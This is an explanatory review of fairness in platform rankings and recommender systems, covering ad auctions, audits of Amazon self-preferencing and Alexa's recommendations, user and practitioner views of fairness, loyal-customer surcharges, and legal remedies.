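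Reimers and Waldfogel call a ranking biased if a different ranking could increase the benefit to buyers or the revenue to sellers without reducing the other. The hotel ranking is biased by this definition because swapping the two hotels would help guests and raise the hotels' total revenue. But a ranking that puts a more expensive hotel first because it brings in more revenue for hotels as a whole would not count as biased, even if guests would rather see the cheaper one. The definition therefore covers favouritism between sellers but leaves out some of what users would call price steering.

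### How an advert auction picks a winner

Platforms commonly sell advert slots by auction and rank the bids by how much each advert should earn per appearance. Say a ramen shop has a click rate of 6 percent and bids 50 cents per click, while a curry house has a click rate of 10 percent and bids 20 cents:

ramen shop: 0.06 × 50 = 3 cents per appearance,

curry house: 0.10 × 20 = 2 cents per appearance.

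The ramen shop wins the slot, although diners are more likely to click on the curry house. Over 1,000 appearances, the ramen shop gets 60 clicks, while the curry house would have gotten 100. The curry house would have to bid more than 30 cents to win.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. For the ramen shop this is 2/0.06 = 33 cents per click, so the platform earns €20 from the 1,000 appearances. Taking click rates into account gives diners some protection, because a restaurant with a click rate of 1 percent would have to bid more than €3 to win this slot.

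Whether diners lose out depends on why the ramen shop bids more. The most that a click is worth to a seller is

P(order after a click) × profit per order.

Suppose both restaurants make €5 per order and bid what a click is worth to them. Then 10 percent of people who click on the ramen shop must be ordering, compared with 4 percent for the curry house. The ramen shop gets six orders from 1,000 appearances, where the curry house would have got four, so the bid contains information about quality that the click rate misses. Now suppose instead that 5 percent of people who click on either restaurant order. The ramen shop must then be making €10 per order and the curry house €4, and the auction produces three orders where the curry house would have had five. A high bid can mean a popular product or just a large profit margin, and the platform earns the same either way.

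### Adverts in Amazon's search results

For *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Dash, Ghosh and colleagues ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the US, India, Germany and France. They collected more than two million organic results and 638,000 sponsored ones. They report that nearly 30 percent of results were adverts, although these totals imply slightly less than a quarter. In 85 percent of cases, at least one advert came before the first organic result.

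Almost half of the adverts were for products that did not appear on the first three pages of organic results. In more than half of the comparisons, the top adverts were 50 percent more expensive than the top organic results. In a search for baby wipes, for example, the first four results were all adverts, with an average price of $25.80, while the first four organic results averaged $18.83. The more expensive packets may contain more wipes. One of the advertised products was also the second organic result, so its seller was paying to appear just above a position it already had for free.

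A poor organic position does not prove that a product is bad, since good new products also start low. And because Amazon's organic order depends on earlier clicks and purchases, adverts can affect it later. Dash and colleagues cite an FTC lawsuit alleging that, in Amazon's own experiments, shoppers were 46 times more likely to click on advertised products. Much of that difference may come from where the adverts appear. But if clicks on adverts count towards the organic ranking, a seller can buy a good position and keep some of that advantage after it stops paying.

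### Why self-preferencing is hard to prove

Even without self-preferencing, a platform's own products may rank highly because they are cheaper, arrive faster or are better liked. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, compared products in searches that returned at least one Amazon brand. The Amazon-branded products cost $26 on average and had about 20,000 customer ratings, while the others cost $38 and had fewer than 8,000.

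Researchers have two main ways of allowing for this, which Reimers and Waldfogel set out. One is to control for visible quality:

position = effect of price, ratings, delivery and so on + ψ × [1 if the platform owns the product, otherwise 0].

If ψ is −4, the platform's products appear four places higher than rivals that look equally good. The test's weakness is that researchers can't see everything shoppers care about. If the platform's batteries last longer than their star rating suggests, a deserved position will show up as favouritism.

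The other test compares how well products sell after the platform has put them in the same position, allowing for price. If the platform's batteries and a rival's each spend a week in third place, and the platform's sell 10 packs while the rival's sell 15, the platform has probably ranked its own too high. Researchers can use this test without knowing why shoppers prefer the rival, but they need sales figures, which platforms rarely publish, and they have to assume that a good position raises sales of both kinds of product equally.

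Reimers and Waldfogel simulated rankings in which the platform knew something about product quality that researchers did not. The test for bias based on visible quality was correct in 78 percent of cases, and the test based on sales was correct in 98 percent. When there was no bias, the visible-quality test was correct only 13 percent of the time. Because the simulation was built to include hidden quality, these figures show how badly the visible-quality test can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

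They then applied both tests to real data:

| Products that may get special treatment | Controlling for visible quality | Looking at later sales |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books on the Kindle Daily Deal page, 2022 | Position numbers 24% lower (better) than similar books | Sell 50% less than other books in the same position, so ranked too high |
| Chain hotels on Expedia, 2013 | 0.7 places too low | 2.1 places too low |
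| Major-label songs on Spotify's New Music Friday lists, 2017 | 1.2 places too high | Get 44% more streams than other songs in the same position, so ranked too low |

The tests agree on the direction for Amazon and Expedia but contradict each other for Spotify, in which the major record labels own substantial stakes. Major-label songs ranked higher than similar independent ones, which suggests that Spotify favours its part-owners, but listeners played those songs more than their positions would predict, which suggests the opposite. Neither result is conclusive, because the researchers had streaming figures only for each country's 200 most popular songs and had to guess the rest.

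For the e-books, the sales test implies an enormous bias in favor of Amazon's books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that any Amazon book ranked second or lower belonged at the bottom of the list of about 50. But the sales figures were themselves estimates and may not have counted subscribers' borrowing correctly. This could distort the comparison, because nearly all of Amazon's books are available to borrow and only some of the others are. Reimers and Waldfogel say their results are more an illustration of the method than evidence about real platforms.

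A seller's visible quality may also depend on the platform. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, found that Amazon crosses out some bad reviews of sellers whose goods it stores and ships, and takes responsibility for the problem. In every country studied, it had crossed out more than half of these sellers' reviews with three stars or fewer, but none for sellers who handle their own shipping. The sellers who use Amazon's warehouses had the best ratings when crossed-out reviews were excluded, but worse ratings than the independent shippers in India, the US and Germany when those reviews were included. Amazon has good reason not to blame sellers for its own late deliveries, but shoppers then see ratings that measure different things for different sellers. A test that controls for seller ratings would treat this advantage as quality.

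### Batteries and backpacks in India

*When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), the earliest systematic audit of Amazon's recommendations, avoids some of these problems by comparing two of Amazon's own lists. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues collected recommendations from the pages of 5,352 batteries and 10,775 backpacks on Amazon's Indian site. Each page could have an organic list, headed "customers who viewed this item also viewed", and a list of sponsored products. The researchers counted how many pages recommended each item.

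| Average number of pages recommending each product | Organic list | Sponsored list |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

Only 17 of the batteries were Amazon's own, and 16 of them appeared in the sponsored lists at least once, compared with 978 of the 5,335 other batteries. This does not explain the whole gap in recommendations, because among the batteries that did appear in those lists, Amazon's still averaged 553 recommendations and the others 46.

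Dash and colleagues also simulated a shopper who follows recommendations from product to product and occasionally jumps to a popular item. With the sponsored lists, Amazon's batteries received nearly a quarter of all exposure, 160 percent more than with the organic lists.

The backpacks are more revealing than the batteries, which were already popular in the organic lists. After controlling for ratings, popularity and seller quality, Dash and colleagues found that Amazon's backpacks got fewer organic recommendations but more sponsored ones than comparable backpacks. Shoppers' browsing therefore does not explain why Amazon promoted them so heavily.

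The comparison treats the organic lists as neutral, although they reflect browsing that earlier adverts may have influenced. Sponsored lists are also supposed to differ from organic ones because sellers pay for them. The study could not show whether Amazon's brands paid for their slots. When the US Congress asked about this in 2019, Amazon replied that it gives up advertising fees when it uses the space for its own products.

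Amazon gives up ad revenue when it takes a sponsored slot for its own product, but this can cost it less than the slot would cost a rival. Suppose two battery makers with equal click rates bid 50 and 30 cents per click. The winner would pay 30 cents, so Amazon gives up 30 cents per click by taking the slot. This is worthwhile if its own battery earns it 40 cents per click. An independent seller who also earned 40 cents per click would lose the auction to the bidder at 50. Dash and colleagues add that Amazon may know what its rivals are bidding, and that reserving slots for itself could make the remaining ones more expensive.

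### Amazon's search rankings

In 2022, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US install a browser extension, which recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 ordinary searches. Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products on average. After the researchers controlled for price, ratings, delivery and how well the product's title matched the search, the advantage was 3.8 places. Sponsored products got a boost of 6.6 places, so the boost for Amazon's brands was nearly 60 percent as large. In other versions of the calculation, that share was as low as 30 percent. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers got no significant boost.

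Controlling for visible quality removed more than a third of the original advantage. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how often people click on or buy each product, and differences in these rates might justify the remaining advantage.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from over a million daily observations of Amazon's sites in Germany, France and the UK. They measured a product's visibility in organic results across the whole site instead of its position in particular searches. One study used products that several sellers offer. Amazon picks one seller as the default, and its choice changes over time, so they could check whether the same product became more visible when Amazon was the default seller. This happened in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where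 the advantage was 4.9 percent. In the other study, they found that Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible than similar own-brand products from other sellers, after controlling for quality.

Both findings can be true, because a brand may rank high in the searches where it appears but appear in far fewer searches than its rivals. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also left out adverts, where the Indian audit found the largest advantage. In the study of default sellers, they controlled for each product's sales rank. If Amazon's favouritism had raised a product's past sales, this control would make some of the resulting visibility look deserved.

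A sudden change in rankings is better evidence of self-preferencing than a snapshot, because products rarely become much better or worse overnight. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, searched for 100 common terms every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites between mid-2023 and March 2024. After controls for price, ratings and a few other characteristics, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products, the largest advantage of any common brand. In September 2023 the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which subjected it to a ban on self-preferencing. About two months later, the advantage fell abruptly to about 20 places, while other major brands kept their positions. The same thing happened outside the EU.

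This suggests that at least ten of the 30 places did not depend on what shoppers wanted. However, the individual Amazon products that Waldfogel followed lost only about two places on average. Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared in the results, and Amazon brands' share of the listings fell by about a third. Amazon may have changed its ranking or stopped selling some of the products that had ranked well. The cause is also unclear from the timing, because the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the EU's decision.

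### Whether the favoured order harms shoppers

In 2023, the economists Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, who had earlier studied Amazon's rankings in the US, tested how shoppers choose when Amazon's brands are hidden. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025) analyses choices by 1,579 shoppers who had installed a browser extension. The extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers, hid the same number of random products from others, and hid nothing from the rest. Everyone chose products in six categories, including batteries and socks. One in three participants received one of the products they chose, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully.

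Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery times to those chosen by shoppers who could. Hiding the brands did not make shoppers search for longer or visit other shops more. The main difference was that shoppers who couldn't see the brands chose products with fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average compared with 28,000.

The researchers then used these choices to model what shoppers value. In the model, removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumers' benefit by 5.4 percent, or 17 cents per search, compared with 3 percent for removing the same number of random products. But Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than similar-looking products, and about five places higher after accounting for appeal that shoppers' choices revealed but the listings did not, so hidden quality explains only a small part of the advantage.

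Even so, moving Amazon's brands down by five or six places would make shoppers about 0.3 percent worse off in the model. Farronato and colleagues explain that some people particularly like these brands and benefit from finding them quickly. When a similar product from another company cost $25, participants said they would pay $1.75 less on average for Amazon's version, but a sizeable group would pay more.

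This is good evidence that shoppers lose little from the favoured order in the short run. However, it comes from a model, covers frequent shoppers who use a computer, and does not include what might happen if rivals gave up or stopped improving their products. One of the economists, Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the research.

The result is weak evidence about whether Amazon treats rivals fairly. A loss of 0.3 percent is about one cent per search, so shoppers would hardly notice if Amazon ranked its own brands lower, but moving up five places might matter a great deal to a rival battery maker. If providers deserve exposure in proportion to merit, Amazon could give rivals more exposure at almost no cost to shoppers.

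### The objection to a paid order

Most users have no view on how many places in a list a product such as a battery deserves, but they take the order of the list as a judgement about which items are best for them. When payment or ownership changes that order and users can't see that it has, the platform leads them to believe something false. Their complaint is therefore at least partly about deception, as Deldjoo and colleagues suggested.

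The premise that people can't see the change is the most disputable, since Amazon labels its adverts. But the labels are small and grey, and some read "Featured from Amazon brands" instead of "Sponsored". According to a 2019 survey cited in both of Dash and colleagues' audits of sponsored results, about half of Amazon's customers did not recognise the adverts. Self-preferencing in organic results has no comparable label.

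In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey, consumers overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favours its own products, and most said that proof would not change how they shop there. This weakens the claim that platforms deceive everyone. But a general suspicion doesn't help shoppers much with an actual choice, because they can't correct the list without knowing which results are in the wrong place.

Defenders of paid placement reply that bids may signal quality, because a seller whose product people want can afford to pay more for each click. The auction example shows that this is possible but depends on profit margins. Farronato and colleagues' model provides a rough test based on shoppers' real choices. At the same price and position, and with similar ratings and delivery, being sponsored reduced a product's appeal by as much as a price increase of about $2. If bids had revealed hidden quality, we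 would expect sponsored products to be more appealing than their listings suggested. The sponsored products may have been worse, or shoppers may have avoided anything labelled as an advert. The estimate can't distinguish between these explanations, although the second would mean that some people notice the labels.

Adverts can also help newcomers get noticed. Amazon presents them this way, and many sellers have used them to increase their sales. But a new seller needs money to benefit, and larger companies can usually bid more. In the Indian audit, four-fifths of the independent batteries never appeared in the sponsored lists. Amazon also shows adverts only from sellers good enough to compete to be a product's default seller. A platform that mainly wanted to help newcomers could give them some exposure for free, as Uber Eats does with its bonus for little-known restaurants.

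The hardest defense of self-preferencing to dismiss is that shops have always done it. Supermarkets put their own brands at eye level, next to the famous brand and in similar packaging, and few customers consider this unfair. Own brands account for almost 20 percent of products sold in physical shops but only 2.5 percent of what Farronato and colleagues' participants had bought on Amazon. Anyone who objects to Amazon favoring its own brands has to explain why this is worse than what supermarkets do.

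One difference is market power. Reimers and Waldfogel note that a shop with strong competitors can't promote poor products for long, because customers will leave. Amazon's customers may be less likely to leave, judging by what they told Jürgensmeier and Skiera. Another difference is what the order seems to mean. Someone who types "batteries" into a search box has asked a question and may reasonably take the first result as the answer, whereas someone looking at a supermarket shelf hasn't asked which batteries are best. This second point seems stronger in that it also applies to small platforms. It also implies that a page openly presented as a shop's own promotions is less objectionable than a search result.

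### When an assistant names one product

An assistant that recommends a single product gives users even more reason to take its choice as an answer. When someone asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to buy something, it typically describes one product and adds it to the cart. It may explain that the product is "a top result" or "Amazon's Choice". The second-ranked product, which would still get some attention in a list, gets none.

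To audit Amazon, Dash and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 requests to Alexa and ran the same searches on Amazon's website. They then showed each of 100 people ten pairs of products, with Alexa's choice and the website's top result in each pair. People preferred the website's result in 73 percent of cases.

Alexa's choice was often not the best answer even by Amazon's standards, since Amazon's own search engine had ranked another product first. The test does not show that money was the reason. People saw only the titles, prices and ratings, while Alexa's choice may also have depended on other things, such as delivery. Dash and colleagues say the choices might be self-preferencing, depending on who sold the products.

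If an assistant did take payment into account, users would find it harder to notice than in a list. A diner who sees both the ramen shop's advert and the curry house can ignore the advert, but one who hears only about the ramen shop doesn't know that there was a better match. If the software also completes the purchase, a "Sponsored" label on the page helps only if the software takes it into account. Researchers could test this by showing the software the same products several times, changing only the label or the order, and checking whether it buys something different.

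## How practitioners and users understand fairness differently

People who build recommender systems and people who use them both say fairness matters, but they tend to mean different things by it. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) compared the two groups at one large Chinese platform for local services such as meals, travel and entertainment. In April and May 2021, they interviewed 20 users and 10 employees for 30 to 75 minutes each. They asked what participants valued in recommendations, how they understood each value and how well the platform supported it. Fairness was one of five values that emerged, along with recommendation quality, privacy, transparency and trustworthiness.

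The users were all between 20 and 40. Seven were students and five had technical jobs. The ten employees all worked on the recommender: six were algorithm engineers, two were product managers and two were software architects. Chen and colleagues give examples of people who held each view but don't say how many did, so the interviews show which ideas of fairness exist but not how common they are. For prices, representative surveys such as those by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius provide some of this missing information.

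### Equal lists or equal prices

For the employees, fairness between users meant that everyone gets information of the same quality. One architect was concerned about users who are bad at telling good offers from poor ones, because poor recommendations hurt them most. Fairness between items meant that items of the same quality have the same right to appear. For one engineer, this included both how often and how well the platform displays an item.

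In practice, the employees mostly worried about the long tail. They feared that neglected businesses would leave the platform, and tried to recommend them more often to users who might like them. The engineers tended to track the exposure of long-tail items, while the product managers talked about balancing fairness to users, fairness to items and the platform's own targets. Several employees regretted that there was no established way to ensure fairness among items.

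The users' main concern about fairness between users was whether they paid more than others for the same thing. Several mentioned "ripping off familiar customers", the belief that a platform raises its prices once it knows someone is used to buying an item. One student said she would be offended if the platform treated her differently "in order to make more money".

On fairness between merchants, some users agreed with the employees that products of the same quality should get the same exposure, but they strongly opposed letting merchants bid for promotion. A professor wanted recommendations to depend on word of mouth and not on advertising fees. Users and employees therefore disagree less about items than about prices. On items, they differ over the main threat to equal exposure, which employees think is popularity and users think is paid promotion.

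Two users, a software engineer and an algorithm researcher, also described what amounts to a fear of price steering. Neither wanted recommendations based on their income, and the researcher was afraid that the system would deliberately recommend "something expensive". Chen and colleagues report this under privacy, but it is equally a concern about fairness.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that employees think about the health of the whole platform, while users think about their own experience. One product manager, for example, said that fairness affects the platform's survival. The distinction is only roughly true, since the architect was worried about individual users, and users who object to bidding are partly defending merchants. A clearer difference is that the employees' definitions cover only what the system shows, while users also care about how the platform makes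 money from what it shows.

### Folk theories

Users can't see how a platform sets its prices or orders its lists, so they rely on folk theories, informal explanations of how a technology behaves. One hardware engineer suspected that iPhone owners sometimes pay more for the same item. "Most people believe the phenomenon exists, so do I," she said. A lawyer believed that shops get more recommendations if they pay the platform more. The professor was convinced that bids counted for too much, because the app didn't recommend some restaurants she knew were good.

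Some of these theories are better founded than others. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) reports no evidence that Apple users pay more than PC users for the same goods, although Orbitz steered Mac users towards more expensive hotels.

The theory about bids is broadly right, since delivery platforms openly sell positions. But the professor has weak grounds for thinking that bids count too much, because a good restaurant may also be missing from her list if it is too far away or the system has misjudged her taste.

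The theory about regular customers makes economic sense. The hardware engineer also held it, but she had noticed only that food on the platform was getting more expensive, and she knew that prices were rising in general.

A public dispute a few months earlier may have influenced the interviews, although Chen and colleagues do not name the platform they studied. In December 2020 a blogger ordered from the same restaurant with two accounts on the delivery platform Meituan. According to Caixin Global (2020), delivery cost 6 yuan with a paid membership and 2 yuan without one. Meituan said the difference was due to an error in the customer's stored location, not to membership. TechNode (2020) reported that a Weibo thread about the case had 720 million views and that many users described similar experiences.

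The blogger's test does not show who was right, because delivery fees can depend on distance, and a wrong location could produce the same difference as a surcharge for members. The similar reports are not much better evidence, because people who found no difference had little reason to post.

The allegation also changed as it was retold. China Media Project describes it as existing customers paying more than new ones, which differs from saying that paid members pay more, since a paid member may have joined the week before. In July 2021, TechNode wrote that platforms appeared to charge their most loyal customers more. Complaints continued for years, and in January 2026 Chinese regulators issued rules against the practice, according to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026).

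Users also carry suspicion from one platform to another. The algorithm researcher called it "common sense" that platforms use data to charge people different prices, but said she had never observed this on the platform in the study. An honest platform can therefore lose its users' trust because of what they have heard about its competitors. Technical knowledge does not seem to prevent this suspicion, since the algorithm researcher and a hardware engineer were among the most suspicious.

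Users find it hard to check their suspicions because recommendations are personalised. If two friends see different restaurants at the top of their screens, the reason may be their tastes, their locations or a merchant's payment, and they have no neutral list for comparison. Prices are easier to check, because two people can look up the same dish at the same moment, much as the blogger did. Opacity therefore hinders complaints about paid positions more than complaints about prices.

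Most of the users did not mind the lack of transparency in itself, since choosing a meal is a minor decision. They wanted explanations mainly when something went wrong. In those cases, the algorithm researcher wanted to know whether the mistake was accidental or made deliberately for profit. The platform's existing explanations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating", did not cover this, and several users had never noticed them.

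### When helping small restaurants looks like advertising

Users' suspicion of paid promotion makes it harder for platform employees to help small restaurants. The platform may rank a restaurant near the top to support newcomers or because the restaurant has paid, and a diner who doesn't recognise the name can't tell which. A designer told Chen and colleagues that whenever he saw a new shop in his recommendations, he felt "like they are paying a lot of money".

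Suppose an app reserves 20% of the places in its list for little-known restaurants, to be fair to them, and sells another 20% to restaurants that the diner also hasn't heard of. A diner who assumes that every unfamiliar restaurant has paid will think that 40% of the list is sold, twice the true share. If the app then doubles the share it reserves for little-known restaurants, the diner will think that 60% is sold, although the app sells no more places than before. Labels on the adverts solve this only if diners notice them and believe that the unlabelled restaurants haven't paid.

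Chen and colleagues point out that a long-tail recommendation can also make users doubt that the app treats them as well as other users, if it doesn't suit them and comes without a plausible explanation. These users may be right, because a guarantee for items can push unpopular restaurants towards the diners whose tastes the app knows least.

However, extra exposure for small restaurants need not annoy anyone. Almost all the users in the study wanted to see something different, and many were bored with familiar recommendations. They also complained when the app filled their lists with kinds of food they would never order. The app could satisfy both users and employees if it matched little-known restaurants with diners who would like them.

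### Passing both measures and failing both tests

An app can do well on the employees' definitions of fairness and still do what users object to. Suppose it shows 200 diners the same two restaurants, a ramen shop and a curry house. Half of the diners are regular customers and half are new. Within each group, half prefer ramen and half prefer curry, and each of these four subgroups is split evenly between people who open the app at lunch and people who open it at dinner. All the diners live equally far from both restaurants.

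The ramen shop bids more at lunch and the curry house bids more at dinner, and the app always puts the higher bidder first. It charges new customers €3 for delivery and regular customers €5, because it predicts that the regulars will order anyway.

The app then checks its fairness with the usual measures of list quality and exposure. On the NDCG scale, a list scores 1 if the diner's favourite comes first and 0.63 if it comes second. In both groups, half of the diners see their favourite first, so the average score is

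(1 + 0.63) / 2 = 0.82.

The gap between regular and new customers is zero. Each restaurant is first on half of the lists, so each also has an average exposure of 0.82. Equal numbers of diners prefer ramen and curry, so this equal exposure is also proportional to merit.

The table compares this app with one that ranks by taste and charges everyone €4.

| | Ranked by taste, one fee | Ranked by bids, two fees |
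|---|---|---|
| Average list quality, regular customers | 1 | 0.82 |
| Average list quality, new customers | 1 | 0.82 |
| Gap in quality | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure of each restaurant | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Delivery fee, regular customers | €4 | €5 |
| Delivery fee, new customers | €4 | €3 |
| Lists that bids have reordered | 0 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Both apps score perfectly on equality because each gives the restaurants the same exposure, putting every restaurant first on half of the lists. The app that ranks by taste puts each restaurant first for the diners who prefer it.

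Average quality falls from 1 to 0.82. If the app's operators tracked this average, they would learn that its lists had got worse, but not that bids were the cause. A stricter exposure measure, such as the one by Diaz and colleagues that considers each information need separately, would also detect that ramen lovers often see the curry house first, but not why. If every diner liked both restaurants equally, list quality would be perfect whichever restaurant had paid. None of these scores includes the delivery fee.

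The users' two tests are simple enough to write down:

fee gap = fee for regular customers − fee for new customers, for the same meal, time and distance,

bid effect = share of lists whose order would change if every bid were zero.

Here the fee gap is €2 and the bid effect is 50 percent. A platform could calculate both from data it already holds, but outsiders can measure the fee gap only by experiment and can hardly measure the bid effect at all. The fee gap would show the platform where to expect complaints, though such a gap is not always unfair, since many people accept student discounts.

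### Whether users notice fairness to providers

American students seem to have thought less about providers, the people behind the items. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at a US state university, half of whom were studying computing or a related field. When asked how recommendations could be unfair to users, very few said they had thought about fairness to providers, though the question's focus on users may partly explain this. After a short discussion of how recommendations affect providers, many said that fairness to them mattered. One pointed out that sellers on Amazon and musicians on Spotify are at a disadvantage compared with those who are already big.

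Their support was conditional. The interviewers asked the students to imagine that the lending site Kiva recommended borrowers whom lenders usually overlook. One student called such recommendations "manipulative in some sort of way", and several wanted to choose for themselves between a fair list and a personalised one. This resembles the Chinese users' objection to bids, since in both cases someone has changed the list for a reason the user may not know, although a good cause makes the change easier to defend.

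Sonboli and colleagues warn that the students may have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear, especially about a charity. They add that people's concern for providers may differ on a food delivery app, where less is at stake. The interviews therefore don't show that diners would accept worse recommendations for the sake of restaurants.

Experiments provide better evidence of how people react to fairer lists. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) asked 500 people to rate at least seven films each and then choose one from a list of recommendations. A control group got the most accurate list. For other groups, the researchers adjusted the list so that its share of less popular or low-budget films matched the person's own tastes. Participants chose the added films roughly in proportion to how many the researchers had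 added, and did not rate the recommendations as worse. But they didn't find the adjusted lists fairer unless a message explained the adjustment. In their comments, participants also expressed quite different ideas of what "fairness" meant.

Labels on individual items had little effect in a smaller experiment. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (Khan, Herder and colleagues, 2026), 28 people in the Netherlands ranked 20 songs by preference. They later saw the same songs with labels linking some songs to groups such as female artists or the LGBTQ+ community, and could change their ranking. Twenty-four made no changes. This is weak evidence that listeners don't care about fairness. The songs appeared in the order participants had already chosen, so leaving them in place was easiest, and the labels didn't indicate whether a streaming service had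 treated anyone badly.

Giving listeners control had a larger effect. In *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) built a prototype with controls for popularity, genre variety, and artists' gender and nationality. In 42 sessions with Dutch participants, the recommendations seemed substantially fairer to participants when they had these controls.

All three experiments concern fairness as researchers usually define it, and none involves prices or paid positions, so they don't show whether explanations or controls would satisfy someone who suspects the app of overcharging. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people's judgements of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was good for them than on how the system explained it. If that also applies to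 prices, telling regular customers why they pay €2 more may help them understand the surcharge without making it seem fair.

### Treatment and process as well as outcomes

Some organisations already discuss fairness as more than exposure. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. They grouped the employees' concerns into three kinds of justice from workplace research: how an organisation treats people, how it makes decisions and how it distributes the results.

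Equal exposure would address only some of these concerns. One employee said that a large, clear photo of a smiling face makes lenders more likely to choose that borrower, which could be true even if every borrower appeared equally often. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how much Kiva should "play God" by deciding what is fair, when it could give lenders filters and let them choose.

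The employees also found results hard to judge. The indicators they chose most often included how many visitors become lenders and how many loans near their deadline or target get funded. But nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others, and one employee proposed experimenting with different weights.

The three kinds of justice also help explain the complaints from China. Users who object to bids are objecting to how the platform decides the order, even if the resulting list is good. Those who object to a surcharge for regular customers are objecting partly to the money and partly to how the platform treats people who trust it. However, Kiva is a charity that exists to reduce inequality, and its staff think about fairness in much of their daily work, so staff at commercial platforms may not have similar discussions.

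Providers are largely missing from this research. Chen and colleagues interviewed no merchants. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) found little data on how providers see the fairness of recommender systems, apart from some interviews with musicians. More recently, *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) drew on 40 interviews about a system that recommends job candidates, including interviews with recruiters who use the recommendations and job seekers whose CVs are the items. A similar study of food delivery would be useful because restaurants might disagree with diners about bidding. A new restaurant might resent having to pay for attention, or might see bidding as its only chance to compete with popular restaurants.

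### Fairness work at seven large companies

Others in the industry had ideas of fairness similar to those of the Chinese employees. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). The practitioners wanted to give different groups of users recommendations of equal quality, to stop popular items from becoming ever more popular, and to treat job seekers and content creators fairly regardless of traits such as sex or region.

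Fairness comes up at several points in practitioners' work. When a team collects data for a new model, the company's lawyers say which data it may not use. The practitioners then guess where unfairness might arise and write measures to test their guesses, often relying on intuition. They build the model, test it on past data and look for unexpected results. The company's fairness team usually joins only after testing with real users has begun. By then, changes are harder to make, and the team's advice may refer to an outdated design.

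The practitioners rarely used published fairness measures. They typically wrote more than five new ones per project, because they had no time to read the research or found that it didn't fit their systems. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), which also draws on interviews with practitioners, notes that researchers have introduced dozens of measures but offer little guidance on choosing among them.

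All 11 practitioners spent more than half of their time building and testing models, and 10 percent or less on fairness. If the fairness team asked them to remove one piece of data, they would normally do so, but anything that required a lot of work needed a wider discussion. They may care more about fairness than most of their colleagues, since they agreed to be interviewed about it.

Only one of the remarks that Yan and colleagues quote involves prices, and it concerns fairness to sellers. A practitioner described ranking products lower if government subsidies had made them artificially cheap so that they would dominate the market. This protects competing sellers, but users may see more expensive products as a result. None of the practitioners quoted mentions users paying different prices for the same item.

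The division of labour may explain this. The practitioners described working with legal, data and fairness teams, but Yan and colleagues' map of their work includes no pricing or advertising team. Chen and colleagues interviewed only people who worked on the recommender, and asked them about it. The interviews suggest that people who work on the fairness of recommendations don't usually see prices as part of their job. This doesn't mean that companies ignore what users complain about, since other teams at the same companies may have careful policies on fair prices or on how far bids can change a list.

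Diners have no reason to know about this division. They see the list, the adverts and the delivery fee on one screen and judge them together. If each team checks only its own part, nobody may notice that regular customers are paying more while seeing lists that advertising bids have made worse.

Incentives may better explain why prices are left out than difficulty of measurement does. Supporting small restaurants can help a platform by keeping them on it, while giving up a profitable surcharge or selling fewer positions costs it money. Difficulty of measurement is not a good explanation because a fee gap is much easier to calculate than relevance or exposure, requiring only a comparison of what two groups pay under the same conditions.

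The practitioners often found the fairness team's advice hard to understand or apply, but they described the lawyers' instructions on legal requirements as clear and got them at the start of a project. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one practitioner said. Yan and colleagues doubt that rules this rigid could cover fairness in general, because its meaning depends so much on context. Equal prices may be an exception, because a company can check whether two customers paid the same for the same delivery without first deciding how much exposure each restaurant deserves.

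## Disclosure, bans and equal-treatment duties as remedies

A law can require a platform to disclose a practice, ban the practice, or require the platform to treat providers equally. Suppose again that an app charges regular customers €5 for a delivery and occasional customers €3. Disclosure ends the secrecy, but regular customers still pay €2 more. A ban ends the price difference too. Neither disclosure nor a ban on such pricing helps a noodle shop that ranks below a rival because the rival paid, or below a kitchen the platform owns.

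| Remedy | Complaint it answers | Complaint it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Telling buyers that a price is personalised | Buyers can't see the difference or protect themselves | Some people still pay more |
| Banning personalised prices | Similar buyers pay different prices for the same thing | The platform can still steer people towards dearer items |
| Labelling paid positions | Users mistake a bought position for a recommendation | Providers who can't pay still rank lower |
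| Requiring equal treatment of providers | The platform favours its own products | Rivals can still outbid each other, and prices can still differ |

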